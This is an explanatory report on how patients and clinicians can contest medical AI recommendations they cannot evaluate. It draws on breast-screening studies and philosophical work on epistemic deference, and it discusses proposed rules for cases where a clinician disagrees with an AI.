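# Contesting medical AI decisions that clinicians and patients cannot evaluate

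## What it means to contest a recommendation you cannot check

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a blood test or a doctor's notes, and produces an output that bears on care. In this report, "recommendation" means any such output, including a diagnosis, a risk score, a suggested treatment or a prediction of how long someone will need nursing care. A decision or system is contestable if the people it affects, or the people who use it, can challenge an output and have it reconsidered. Ethicists and lawmakers increasingly ask for contestability in medicine, but many of the people who would challenge an output cannot judge whether it is right.

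Suppose a 58-year-old woman goes for routine breast screening. A radiologist reads her mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and sees nothing wrong. An AI system scores the same image as abnormal and draws a box around a cluster of tiny white specks. Further imaging does not resolve the disagreement. The woman can have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing, or wait for her next screening. The radiologist does not know why the software marked the specks, and the woman cannot judge either opinion.

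Disagreements of this kind are routine in German screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software showed an alert only when a radiologist had marked as normal an image it rated highly suspicious, and the radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women concerned were found to have breast cancer. They rejected the other 1,156. A second radiologist independently reads every German screening mammogram, but a rejected alert was not followed up unless that radiologist had doubts about the image. It is therefore unknown how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real tumours.

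When the disagreement does reach patients, most choose caution. Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, gave 339 people a screening scenario with advice from a physician and an AI. Even when both advised against a biopsy, 25% wanted one. When the two conflicted, 97% followed the physician, while 66% followed the AI if it recommended the biopsy. (These figures must come from different scenarios, and the 97% presumably comes from the one in which the physician recommended the biopsy.) Participants trusted physicians more than AI, and Detjen and colleagues attributed their willingness to follow the AI to risk aversion. In the survey *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, women with a past abnormal mammogram had about eleven times the odds of other women of agreeing to further tests when only the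 AI raised a concern, though the margin of error was very wide. Caution is sensible if a missed cancer is much worse than an unneeded biopsy, but it leads to the same choice whether the AI's flag is right or wrong, so it is not an evaluation of the AI's output.

### Why a person may be unable to judge an output

One obstacle is the system's opacity, which means that users cannot follow how it got from its inputs to its output. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists use AI tools in three departments of a large US hospital. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly worked the AI's results into their own conclusions, and they spent extra time checking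 each result against what they could see themselves. In the breast cancer and bone age departments, radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish this opacity from the difficulty of using training data and test results to evaluate a tool as a whole. In the case of the woman with the specks, the hospital may know the software's error rates precisely, and her radiologist may still have no idea why it marked that cluster. Ploug and Holm (2020) point out in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* that human reasoning is also partly hidden. But a radiologist can ask a colleague what she saw and usually learn something from the answer.

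Lack of medical expertise is a separate obstacle that openness about the system would not remove. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had placed in the top 5% for risk, from women who had no cancer diagnosis in up to six years of follow-up. In about 70% of them, the models had marked only calcifications (small deposits of calcium), mostly of a hazy shape that radiologists call amorphous. None showed a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it, which was the most common feature in a matching set of real cancers. The explanation "the software marked a cluster of amorphous calcifications" is therefore useful to a breast radiologist but means little to most patients.

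Experts also need enough information to judge a case. Two radiologists carried out the Norwegian review, and in half of the cases they could compare the woman's earlier mammograms. They scored 93% of those cases as plainly negative, against 58% of the cases without earlier images. They knew beforehand that none of these women had cancer, so neither figure measures how they would perform in a clinic, but the gap suggests how much a judgement can depend on the images available.

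The remaining obstacle is a lack of time or of a known right answer to check against. In the German programme, the median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination that the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for an untagged one and 99 seconds for one with an alert. Even 99 seconds is too short to reconstruct a neural network's reasoning. The right answer may not be known for years. Screening programmes learn of many missed tumours only as interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. If the woman has the biopsy, she will know fairly soon whether the specks were malignant, but if she declines, it may take years for anyone to find out.

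Even an expert specialist can be unable to check a recommendation because the system is opaque, time is short and there is no known correct answer to compare it with. The patient usually lacks the expertise as well, and relies on a physician who cannot see into the system either. Gerdes (2025) warns of a "double paternalism" in which the physician follows accurate advice without understanding it and the patient then follows the physician.

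### What contesting is, and what it is not

To contest a recommendation is to ask for it to be reconsidered. Several neighbouring acts look similar and do something else.

Asking for an explanation is the act most similar to contesting a recommendation. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a single-centre survey, 90.5% of respondents wanted physicians who disagreed with an AI result to explain why. An explanation can satisfy that wish without changing the decision. Ploug and Holm connect the two acts more closely. They treat contesting as a kind of "why" question and hold that a right to contest is worth having only if it includes a demand for an adequate explanation. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) discusses a broader model procedure, in which the affected person is told about the decision, told that it can be challenged,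 and given an explanation, and can then lodge a challenge that triggers a review. This broader account fits medicine better, because a woman may understand perfectly why the software marked the specks and still have nobody to ask for another look.

Refusing AI involvement keeps the software out of a patient's care, so there is no output to dispute. Withholding consent applies to the procedure, so the woman can decline the biopsy without claiming that the AI is wrong. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, writes that "consent is not contestability" and adds that a right to refuse means something only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Patients who complain after harm seek to establish responsibility or obtain compensation, when it is too late to change the care. A second opinion provides a fresh judgement but does not oblige the first decision-maker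 to reconsider. Holm (2024) lists contestation, a second opinion and refusal of AI as separate rights, alongside a right to know that AI was involved. A patient who does not know this has no reason to use the other rights.

An override is a clinician's or reviewer's decision not to follow the recommendation. It differs from contesting in the power it requires. When the German radiologist overrides an alert by rejecting it, the matter is usually closed, but a patient can only ask someone else to act. This is why Ploug and Holm say that a bare right to contest is empty. Effective contestation is a challenge backed by enough information and power to change the decision when it is wrong. They list thirteen items of information that a patient may need.

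### What a challenge can be about

Patients can challenge a recommendation on grounds other than its output, and these require different knowledge, some of which patients have. Disputing the output, for example by disagreeing with the software's rating of the specks as suspicious, is the hardest kind of challenge for a layperson, although it is the kind people tend to picture.

The input data may be wrong, out of date or incomplete. If the woman had a benign biopsy at the same spot four years ago and her file does not mention it, she is the person in the room best able to point out the omission, and she can do so without knowing any radiology.

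The system may also be a poor fit for this patient. A commentary for radiologists, AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that the same model gives different numbers in a different population, and that an accurate tool can become less accurate without visibly malfunctioning. In the Norwegian review, women in the highest category of breast density accounted for 11% of the false alarms and 3% of the correctly flagged cancers. A woman who knows she has very dense breasts can fairly ask how the system performs on women like her.

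A clinician or patient can challenge the aim the system was built to serve. Software trained to find cancer will find some cancers that would never have troubled the patient, a harm of screening known as overdiagnosis. In the German study, the AI-supported group had an estimated 1.4 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 in the control group. Some of these cases would never spread. The estimated increase in invasive cancers was proportionally smaller, and the margin of error included no increase. Someone who doubts that finding more early lesions is beneficial is disputing the system's aim, and even perfect accuracy would not resolve that doubt.

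Finally, a patient can contest the way the decision was made, including the division of work between software and staff. That division depends on the role the AI plays:

- In triage, the software sorts cases by risk or urgency. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, AI determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, and also helped them detect cancers.
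- As a second reader, it examines a case that a human also examines, as with the German alerts.
- In an advisory role, it suggests a diagnosis or treatment for a clinician to weigh.
- In autonomous reading, its output stands without a human look.
- In coverage review, a health insurer uses it to help decide whether to pay for care.

When a person reviews an AI recommendation, the patient has an interest in whether that review was independent. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong, can undermine that independence. In an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that the typical reader caught fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly left a cancer unmarked. The same readers coped well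 with false alarms, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Radiologists can also discount the AI's advice. In a Swedish trial described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they gave less weight to a flag from the software than to one from a colleague. "A doctor checked it" may therefore mean that the doctor assessed the recommendation independently, accepted it without scrutiny or dismissed it reflexively, and an outsider cannot tell which.

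### How right is "usually right"?

Three measures describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct.

Gommers and colleagues found that AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Specificity was 98.5% for both. The AI-supported figures are for radiologists and software working together, not the software alone. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer, a share close to the trial's. With sensitivity rounded to 80%, the results are as follows.

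| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| No cancer | 149 | 9,771 | 9,920 |
| Total | 213 | 9,787 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is 98.4%, which is lower than the 99.2% that would come from clearing every woman without looking, a rule that would find no cancers at all. Accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. About one in 600 women given an all-clear has a cancer that screening missed, while about seven in ten flags are false alarms. The proportion of false alarms can be higher for software alone. Martiniussen and colleagues note that if the top 5% of scores count as positive, slightly less than 90% of the positives are not cancer.

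The woman with the specks could object to the flag and would probably be right, but that would not make her objection a good one. Someone who objected to every flag would be right seven times in ten and would dismiss every cancer that screening had found. An objection is useful only if it is more likely to be made when the output is wrong than when it is right, and a person who cannot evaluate the output seems to have no way to ensure that.

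The German data suggest that even dissent from experts who can read a mammogram may add little on average. In the AI-supported group, 8,032 examinations went to a panel of radiologists although the software had tagged them as normal. The panel recalled 1,905 of these women for more tests, and 20 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues then modelled a programme in which no human reads the examinations tagged as normal, so screening misses those 20 cancers. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when humans read everything, and recalls were 15% lower than in the control group. The dissent may have mattered a great deal to the 20 women, but it made little difference to the programme's average detection rate.

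A patient who cannot tell when a usually reliable system is wrong might still contribute something by objecting. She might supply a fact the system lacked, such as a missing biopsy record, or prompt a second look from someone able to judge. If her objection does neither, there is a serious argument that she should instead defer to whichever judge has the better track record.

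## Philosophical arguments: should you defer to a system that outperforms you?

Deferring to a source means adopting its judgement because of its standing, without checking its reasons. Patients routinely defer to doctors, and philosophers explained why this can be reasonable long before software could read mammograms. Much of their reasoning also applies to machines, but some of it depends on things that human experts have and neural networks lack.

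### Why relying on experts can be rational

Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can have good reason to believe something even when they hold no evidence for it themselves. If a patient has good reason to think that her doctor has done the work needed to know the diagnosis, she has good reason to believe the doctor. In his view, this holds even if she could not do that work, assess the results or understand them. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. And if it were irrational to rely on what others know, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig considered paradoxical.

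Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had reached a given number in it. A radiologist's reliance on software is therefore consistent with how experts work.

Hardwig accepts that a layperson can raise criticisms, and that one of them may even be devastating, but argues that only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. The layperson may therefore contest the expert's judgement but should not override it, and should accept that her objection may be a bad one even if it still seems good to her. Hardwig thinks a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer, however, if she suspects that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less between peers, who can test each other's arguments directly.

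This account is harder to apply to an opaque system. Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The woman trusts her radiologist, and the radiologist may trust the software's developers, but the developers only know how often the software errs. Nobody knows why it marked this cluster. Hardwig also identifies experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, and it is hard to argue that a neural network has inquired into anything. If deferring to it is rational, the justification must come from something else, most obviously its record of being right.

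### Choosing between experts when one is a machine

The woman's radiologist and the software disagree, so telling her to trust the experts does not help. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem and listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use to solve it: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

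A novice has trouble judging experts' arguments because they consist mostly of what Goldman called esoteric statements, whose truth a person outside the field cannot check. She can still observe whether one expert answers every objection while the other never manages to, which is some sign of greater expertise. Mammography software that draws a box gives no arguments. A system built on a language model can produce long ones, but Goldman warned that quick and smooth replies are a poor guide to expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. His warning seems to apply even more to a system trained to produce fluent text.

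Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Let H be the claim that the specks are malignant. Once one system has flagged them, a flag from a second system multiplies the odds of H by

P(second flags | first flags, H is true) ÷ P(second flags | first flags, H is false).

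If the second system is just as likely to repeat the first one's mistakes as its successes, this ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. In the earlier example, 64 of the 213 flagged women had cancer. If a second system flags 90% of those 64 and also 90% of the other 149, the share with cancer among women flagged twice is still 30%. If it flags 90% of the 64 but only 30% of the 149, the share rises to 56%. Two products trained on similar images may well tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A radiologist who saw the software's box before forming an opinion may also be partly repeating the software's judgment.

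Assessments of human experts' competence include degrees and professional accreditation. Official bodies also assess software. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, mention a device for diabetic eye disease that the US Food and Drug Administration approved to make screening decisions without a clinician's interpretation. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, mention a British approval of a skin cancer system that can also work autonomously. Goldman thought that a human credential ultimately shows that established experts accept the trainee's methods and basic beliefs. Nobody can examine a neural network on its beliefs, so an approval has to rest largely on test results and is therefore mostly a summary of the system's track record.

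Medical AI involves financial interests, since companies sell it and hospitals hope to save money with it. The program itself may operate without social or economic pressures, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) counts in favour of AI systems. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A patient who knows no radiology can still ask who paid for the software's validation study.

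Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. A novice who cannot judge an esoteric claim when the expert makes it may be able to check it later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, for example, but anyone outside on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Software can build a large track record because testers can run one version on many thousands of old mammograms with known outcomes. Few radiologists have a personal record of that size, and fewer still show it to patients.

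Somebody has to compile a track record, and Goldman admits that a novice often cannot get hold of one. In screening, the record will also have gaps wherever nobody followed up a rejected alert. The published figures may describe a version of the software that an update has since replaced. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can solve the novice/expert problem. Both start from the view that a novice who tries to settle the disputed issue herself has very poor prospects, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage.

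### Preemption and the track-record argument

Suppose the woman does obtain a trustworthy record showing that the software is much better than she is at judging mammograms. The software is then an epistemic authority for her, a source much better placed than she is to reach the truth on the subject. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict should replace her own reasons rather than be weighed with them. Linda Zagzebski gave this view its classic form, and Arnon Keren has also defended a version. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (Jarczewski, 2025) traces the view to Joseph Raz's Pre-emption Thesis, which Raz developed to explain how legal and political authorities can bind people.

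The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time about whether a scan shows a tumour, and you are right 70% of the time. Whose answer you use matters only when you disagree, and because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of you is right in those cases. You score equally when you agree, so the software can be more accurate overall only if it is right in most of the disagreements.

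If your errors are unrelated to the software's, you will disagree with it in 34 cases out of 100, and it will be right in 27 of those. If you always follow the software, you will be right in 90 cases. If you back yourself in half of the disagreements, and your choice of which half is unrelated to who is right, you will be right in 80. You can do better than the software only if you can identify disagreements in which it is probably wrong, and the woman who wanted to object to a flag faced the same difficulty.

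This is a good argument for following the software, but I don't think it is a good argument for discarding your own opinion.

In the example, the software is wrong in 7 of the 34 disagreements, or about 21%, and in 3 of the 66 agreements, or under 5%. Someone who ignores their own opinion will be 90% confident in every case. Someone who weighs it will follow the software just as often, but will also know which cases most need a second look. A complete novice, whose guesses are no better than a coin toss, doesn't have this advantage. The software is wrong in 10% of cases whether the novice agrees with it or not, so the novice loses nothing by ignoring their own opinion. Preemption therefore suits a patient with no relevant knowledge much better than a radiologist.

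The system's track record must also be on the specific claim being judged. In the earlier screening example, the system was more than 98% accurate, but deferring to it would mean believing only that a flagged woman has about a three in ten chance of having cancer.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* examines a further problem for preemption, which arises when an expert says something obviously false. Suppose the software reports a lesion in a breast that a surgeon removed years ago. If the patient weighs all her reasons, her certainty that the breast is gone easily outweighs the report. A defender of preemption can reach the same result. Lange notes that Constantin and Grundmann allow evidence against a source's credibility to defeat its authority, and a report on a missing breast is strong evidence that the software has the wrong images. On either view, the patient can reject the report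 without medical training.

A system can be an authority on one question but not on another. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that laypeople face an extra difficulty because the scope of authority is finer-grained than the scope of expertise. Software with an excellent record on routine screening images may have no record on images taken after breast surgery, but both tasks look like "reading mammograms" to a patient.

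### When to withhold deference

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities but rejects preemption for them. He worries, among other things, that an authority may have missed something the user knows. Users may notice when a human expert has done this, but they may assume that an opaque system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. A woman who knows that her file lacks an important biopsy result has reason to think that the system is more likely than average to be wrong about her. A defender of preemption could answer that the published error rate already includes cases in which the system missed something, but that rate is an average over everyone.

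Lange also argues that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation or an incoherent explanation, by which people notice that a human authority is failing. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output is left with no reasons. This last objection applies mainly to clinicians, since a patient who knows no radiology has little reasoning to give up. Dellsén makes a similar distinction in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, arguing that thinking for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for those who serve as experts. Goldman's point about independence is one reason to agree, since a radiologist who simply copies the software gives the patient no new information by agreeing with it.

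In place of preemption Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, on which the output is a weighty reason to be combined with the user's other reasons. His working rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
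- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because a user who finds none of these conditions defers to the system. Its usefulness for contesting decisions depends on whether people who cannot evaluate the output can tell when a condition holds.

A patient can sometimes recognise that she falls outside the validated domain. If a leaflet states that the developers tested the software only on women over 50 without implants, a woman of 43 with implants can see that they did not test it on patients like her. She is unlikely to spot a mismatch in the type of scanner or the way the clinic compresses images, and without the leaflet she cannot check whether she falls within the domain.

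A patient sees only one output, so she has almost no way to detect bias or recurring errors. A radiologist sees many more, but may still be unable to detect a bias from the images. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, cite research in which AI models could identify a patient's race from medical images such as X-rays when trained professionals could not. Finding out whether a system treats groups differently takes an audit of many cases, so the patient can only ask whether anyone has done one.

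A patient can easily notice that authorities disagree if someone tells her, but it is harder for her to judge whether they are "comparably reliable", as Lange's condition requires. If the software is much better than the radiologist, the radiologist's dissent does not meet the condition, and the patient must solve Goldman's problem to find out whether the software is that much better. Even when the dissent meets the condition, this implies only that she should stop deferring, not whom she should believe. Kempt and Nagel, among others, have proposed rules for such cases.

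A patient's most promising ground for contesting a decision is evidence the system lacked. To use the missing biopsy record, the woman only has to know what input the software received. Bjerring and Busch give an example of how much such evidence can matter. In De Fauw and colleagues' 2018 study of eye scans, a deep learning system had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient histories and notes they normally have.

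Patients can misapply this condition too. A woman may object to a flag because she feels well and has no lump, which the software did not know. But most women who attend screening feel well, including most of those whose cancer it finds, so this is weak evidence against the flag. She may need a clinician to tell her whether the fact she supplies matters, much as Hardwig said.

Lange thinks few current systems meet his standards for authority, but he says narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have rigorous clinical validation, a well-defined domain and a way for clinicians to question odd results. That leaves open whether clinicians who use such a system are obliged to follow it or merely allowed to.

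### Are clinicians obliged to follow a better system?

Bjerring and Busch argue that clinicians have a prima facie obligation to defer to AI systems that outperform them, meaning that they should defer unless something outweighs the obligation. A general practitioner who is unsure about a brain scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and is more often right. If an AI system exceeds the specialist in both respects, the specialist should adopt its opinion for the same reason. The obligation might give way, for instance, if medical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or if the patient has a right to refuse AI involvement.

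In their argument, Bjerring and Busch assume a system that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than human practitioners, and they explicitly set aside the weaknesses of the systems of their time. A tool that reads one kind of image better than radiologists but has no access to the patient's history meets only part of that assumption, so the obligation to follow it is weaker.

Bjerring and Busch's main concern is that an obligation to follow a system that outperforms doctors would undermine patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together so that the patient can make an informed decision. They imagine an opaque system that ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can pass on the recommendation and the likely side effects, but cannot explain why this operation is more likely to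 succeed than a smaller one. If the doctor follows the system, as obliged, the patient loses the explanation that would let her take part in the decision. She also loses her best means of contesting it, because nobody can tell her the reasons behind it.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities, and argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. Kerasidou and Kerasidou summarise this understanding as recognising that something is true, appreciating why its truth matters, and being able to act on it.

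This may not defeat the track-record argument. A thermometer understands nothing, yet a nurse should trust its reading of a patient's temperature over the feel of her own hand. Some AI systems already seem to serve as epistemic authorities, and Lange takes this as a reason to reject theories that require an authority to have beliefs.

Ferrario and colleagues propose that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Any obligation to defer is then owed to the hybrid. The proposal fits the screening evidence quite well, because the Swedish trial measured radiologists and software working together. It is harder to apply to the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, where some radiologists accepted the software's results without much reflection. If those radiologists added nothing of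 their own, it is doubtful that any hybrid expert existed, and their patients were in effect deferring to the software alone.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou start from a different place but reach a similar conclusion, that AI should be a tool under the authority of medical practice. Following the philosopher Dylan Mirek Popowicz, they argue that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific practice the doctor belongs to. They think AI should be subordinate to that practice because medicine looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations. The contrast is less sharp than they make it. They cite randomised trials as one way medicine tries to close gaps in its causal knowledge, but a trial can show that a treatment works without showing how. Researchers can also run a randomised trial of AI-supported screening, as the Swedish team did.

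### Does reliability make explanation unnecessary?

The ethicist Alex John London draws this comparison with ordinary medicine. According to Kerasidou and Kerasidou, he argues that how a machine learning tool surpasses doctors is no more mysterious than how lithium stabilises mood, and that the ability to produce good results matters more than the ability to explain them. Durán and Jongsma take a related position. In Lange's summary, they hold that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. If they are right, the woman's radiologist can rely on well-tested software without knowing why it marked the specks.

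In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Sune Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View. (He is not the Holm who writes with Ploug.) He contrasts it with the Explanation View, according to which clinicians also need an explanation of the individual output. He grants that validation may sometimes be enough, but he thinks that decisions doctor and patient are supposed to share require more, for the reason the double mastectomy example illustrates.

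A difference in feedback also weakens the comparison with lithium. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows from the trial what usually happens, and can watch how her patient responds and change the treatment if it fails. A radiologist who relies on the software's all-clear may get no such signal for years. The software's reliability can justify a policy of following it, but clinicians and patients cannot use that reliability to identify the individual errors they would need to contest.

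Some ethicists defend interpretable systems, whose workings users can follow, even if they are somewhat less accurate. They point out that an accurate output helps patients only if clinicians respond to it well, and clinicians who distrust an opaque system may ignore it when it is right. A less accurate system that clinicians understand could therefore lead to better care. These ethicists also cite evidence that simpler models sometimes perform about as well as opaque ones, in which case nobody has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Their argument depends heavily on how clinicians respond to explanations, which is an empirical question.

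Lim and colleagues make a more modest case. They accept that researchers can test a system's reliability and fairness without knowing how it works, but argue that transparency adds the chance to engage with the system's reasons. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. Lim and colleagues concede that she would have reached the same treatment by deferring to an opaque model, but she would not have learned anything. And if the model had wrongly linked the condition to ethnicity, knowing that it had used ethnicity could have let her catch the mistake.

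This works only if the explanation is faithful to the model. Lim and colleagues set aside explanations that only loosely approximate how a system reaches its results. Holm describes a related problem with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps show which areas mattered but not why, so clinicians tend to assume the software responded to the features they would have noticed themselves. Likewise, the radiologist may take the box around the woman's specks as confirmation of a suspicion about their shape when the software was responding to something else.

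A common reply to all demands for explanation is that they are a double standard, since human reasoning is partly hidden too. People are often wrong about why they decided something and give a plausible explanation afterwards. If patients accept this from doctors, it seems unfair to reject more accurate software for the same fault.

The reply succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of how a system reached its output, since no doctor could provide one either. But a radiologist who asks a colleague about the specks wants a reason she can check. The colleague might say that the specks look unchanged since 2022, and she can open the older images to check. That reason is useful even if it was not what first led the colleague to that conclusion. Lange similarly says that human experts share a framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasoning. Kerasidou and Kerasidou add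 that training and clinical procedures constrain what doctors do, however their minds work.

Software could therefore meet the human standard without becoming fully transparent, by supplying claims about the case that a clinician can verify. Good evidence about the system's performance may also help. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can contribute much of the explainability that patients and physicians need to decide for themselves. Validation can show them how far to trust the system in general, but contesting a particular output will usually require a reason specific to that case.

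### From believing an output to acting on it

Even a patient who defers completely to the system about what to believe still has to decide what to do. Holm argues that no output can settle this for her, however accurate it is, because reasoning about treatment includes premises about what matters to the patient. A treatment might prevent her from doing something she values highly, or conflict with her religion.

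In the biopsy decision, let p be the probability that the specks are malignant, m the harm of leaving a cancer undiagnosed and c the harm of an unneeded biopsy, with both harms as the patient sees them. A biopsy is worth having if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means p is greater than c ÷ (c + m). A woman who considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy should accept a biopsy whenever the probability exceeds 2%. For a woman who considers it 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. If the software estimates a 5% probability, the first woman should have the biopsy and the second should wait, even if both fully believe the estimate.

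Hardwig limited his case for deference to claims for which there is evidence, so it does not cover how much a particular woman should mind a biopsy, which radiology cannot establish. Popowicz, as Kerasidou and Kerasidou present him, says that the right treatment for a patient depends partly on values and needs the patient's own input. The doctor's role is to help the patient see what counts as a good reason.

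Bjerring and Busch think that doctor and patient can handle conflicts of this kind themselves. If a system is designed only to eradicate a disease and its recommendation is unacceptable to the patient, they can look for an alternative, but they first have to notice the conflict. A recommendation to remove both breasts includes some trade-off between the chance of survival and the loss of the breasts, and doctor and patient may be unable to see that trade-off if the system is opaque. The same is true of software that reports only "biopsy advised", since somebody chose the probability threshold at which that message appears. A patient who cannot judge the specks can still object to the threshold if someone tells her what it is and what probability the software calculated for her.

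## When clinician and machine disagree: proposed rules and a probability model

A clinician who disagrees with a usually reliable AI system still has to decide what to do, sometimes within the hour. Bioethicists have proposed several rules for these cases, and *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) applies the main ones to one hypothetical patient.

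A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery. Untreated, an acute embolism can kill up to 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, which keeps clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely, and this patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. The clot is also in one of the lung's smaller arteries, where it may not need treatment. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

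The hospital uses a fictional system called PE-TER, which recommends treatments for embolism. Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that it performs about as well as clinicians and that the hospital has used it for more than five years. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

### Four proposals

Dr. Parker could defer to PE-TER, but Bjerring and Busch's argument does not require her to, since it covers systems that outperform clinicians and PE-TER only matches them. Pozzi and colleagues also discuss a milder view from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who imagine a clinician and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses of a skin disease with similar confidence. Grote and Berens do not propose a general rule, but they think deferring seems reasonable in this case, especially for a novice, because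 the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

Pozzi and colleagues object that good performance alone doesn't justify treating a system as an expert. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar patients and their outcomes, but Dr. Parker can see how ill the patient looks and hear that the patient is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues also say that claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated, relying on a 2024 paper by Drogt and colleagues that appeared before the German and Swedish screening results. Those results concern radiologists working with software and are not evidence about treating an embolism, but they make general scepticism about accuracy a weak reason to reject deference. The point about what Dr. Parker can see and hear is stronger, because it holds even if PE-TER is very accurate.

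The case also raises a simpler objection. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares the patient with stable, otherwise healthy people who did best on a full dose. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so PE-TER seems to use the wrong comparison group. If Dr. Parker finds that out, she has a specific reason to distrust the recommendation, whatever she thinks about the authority of AI in general.

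Another proposal is to let Dr. Parker overrule the system. Laws and professional guidelines often require that a human be able to do this. In the survey *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm. Only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

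Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines call for clinicians to overrule AI when necessary but don't define when that is. With so little guidance, a clinician who dislikes algorithms can use this power badly. As an example of the harm overruling can do, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge a lack of documented medical examples. One reason may be that, as with the rejected alerts in German screening, nobody routinely finds out whether the clinician or the AI was right.

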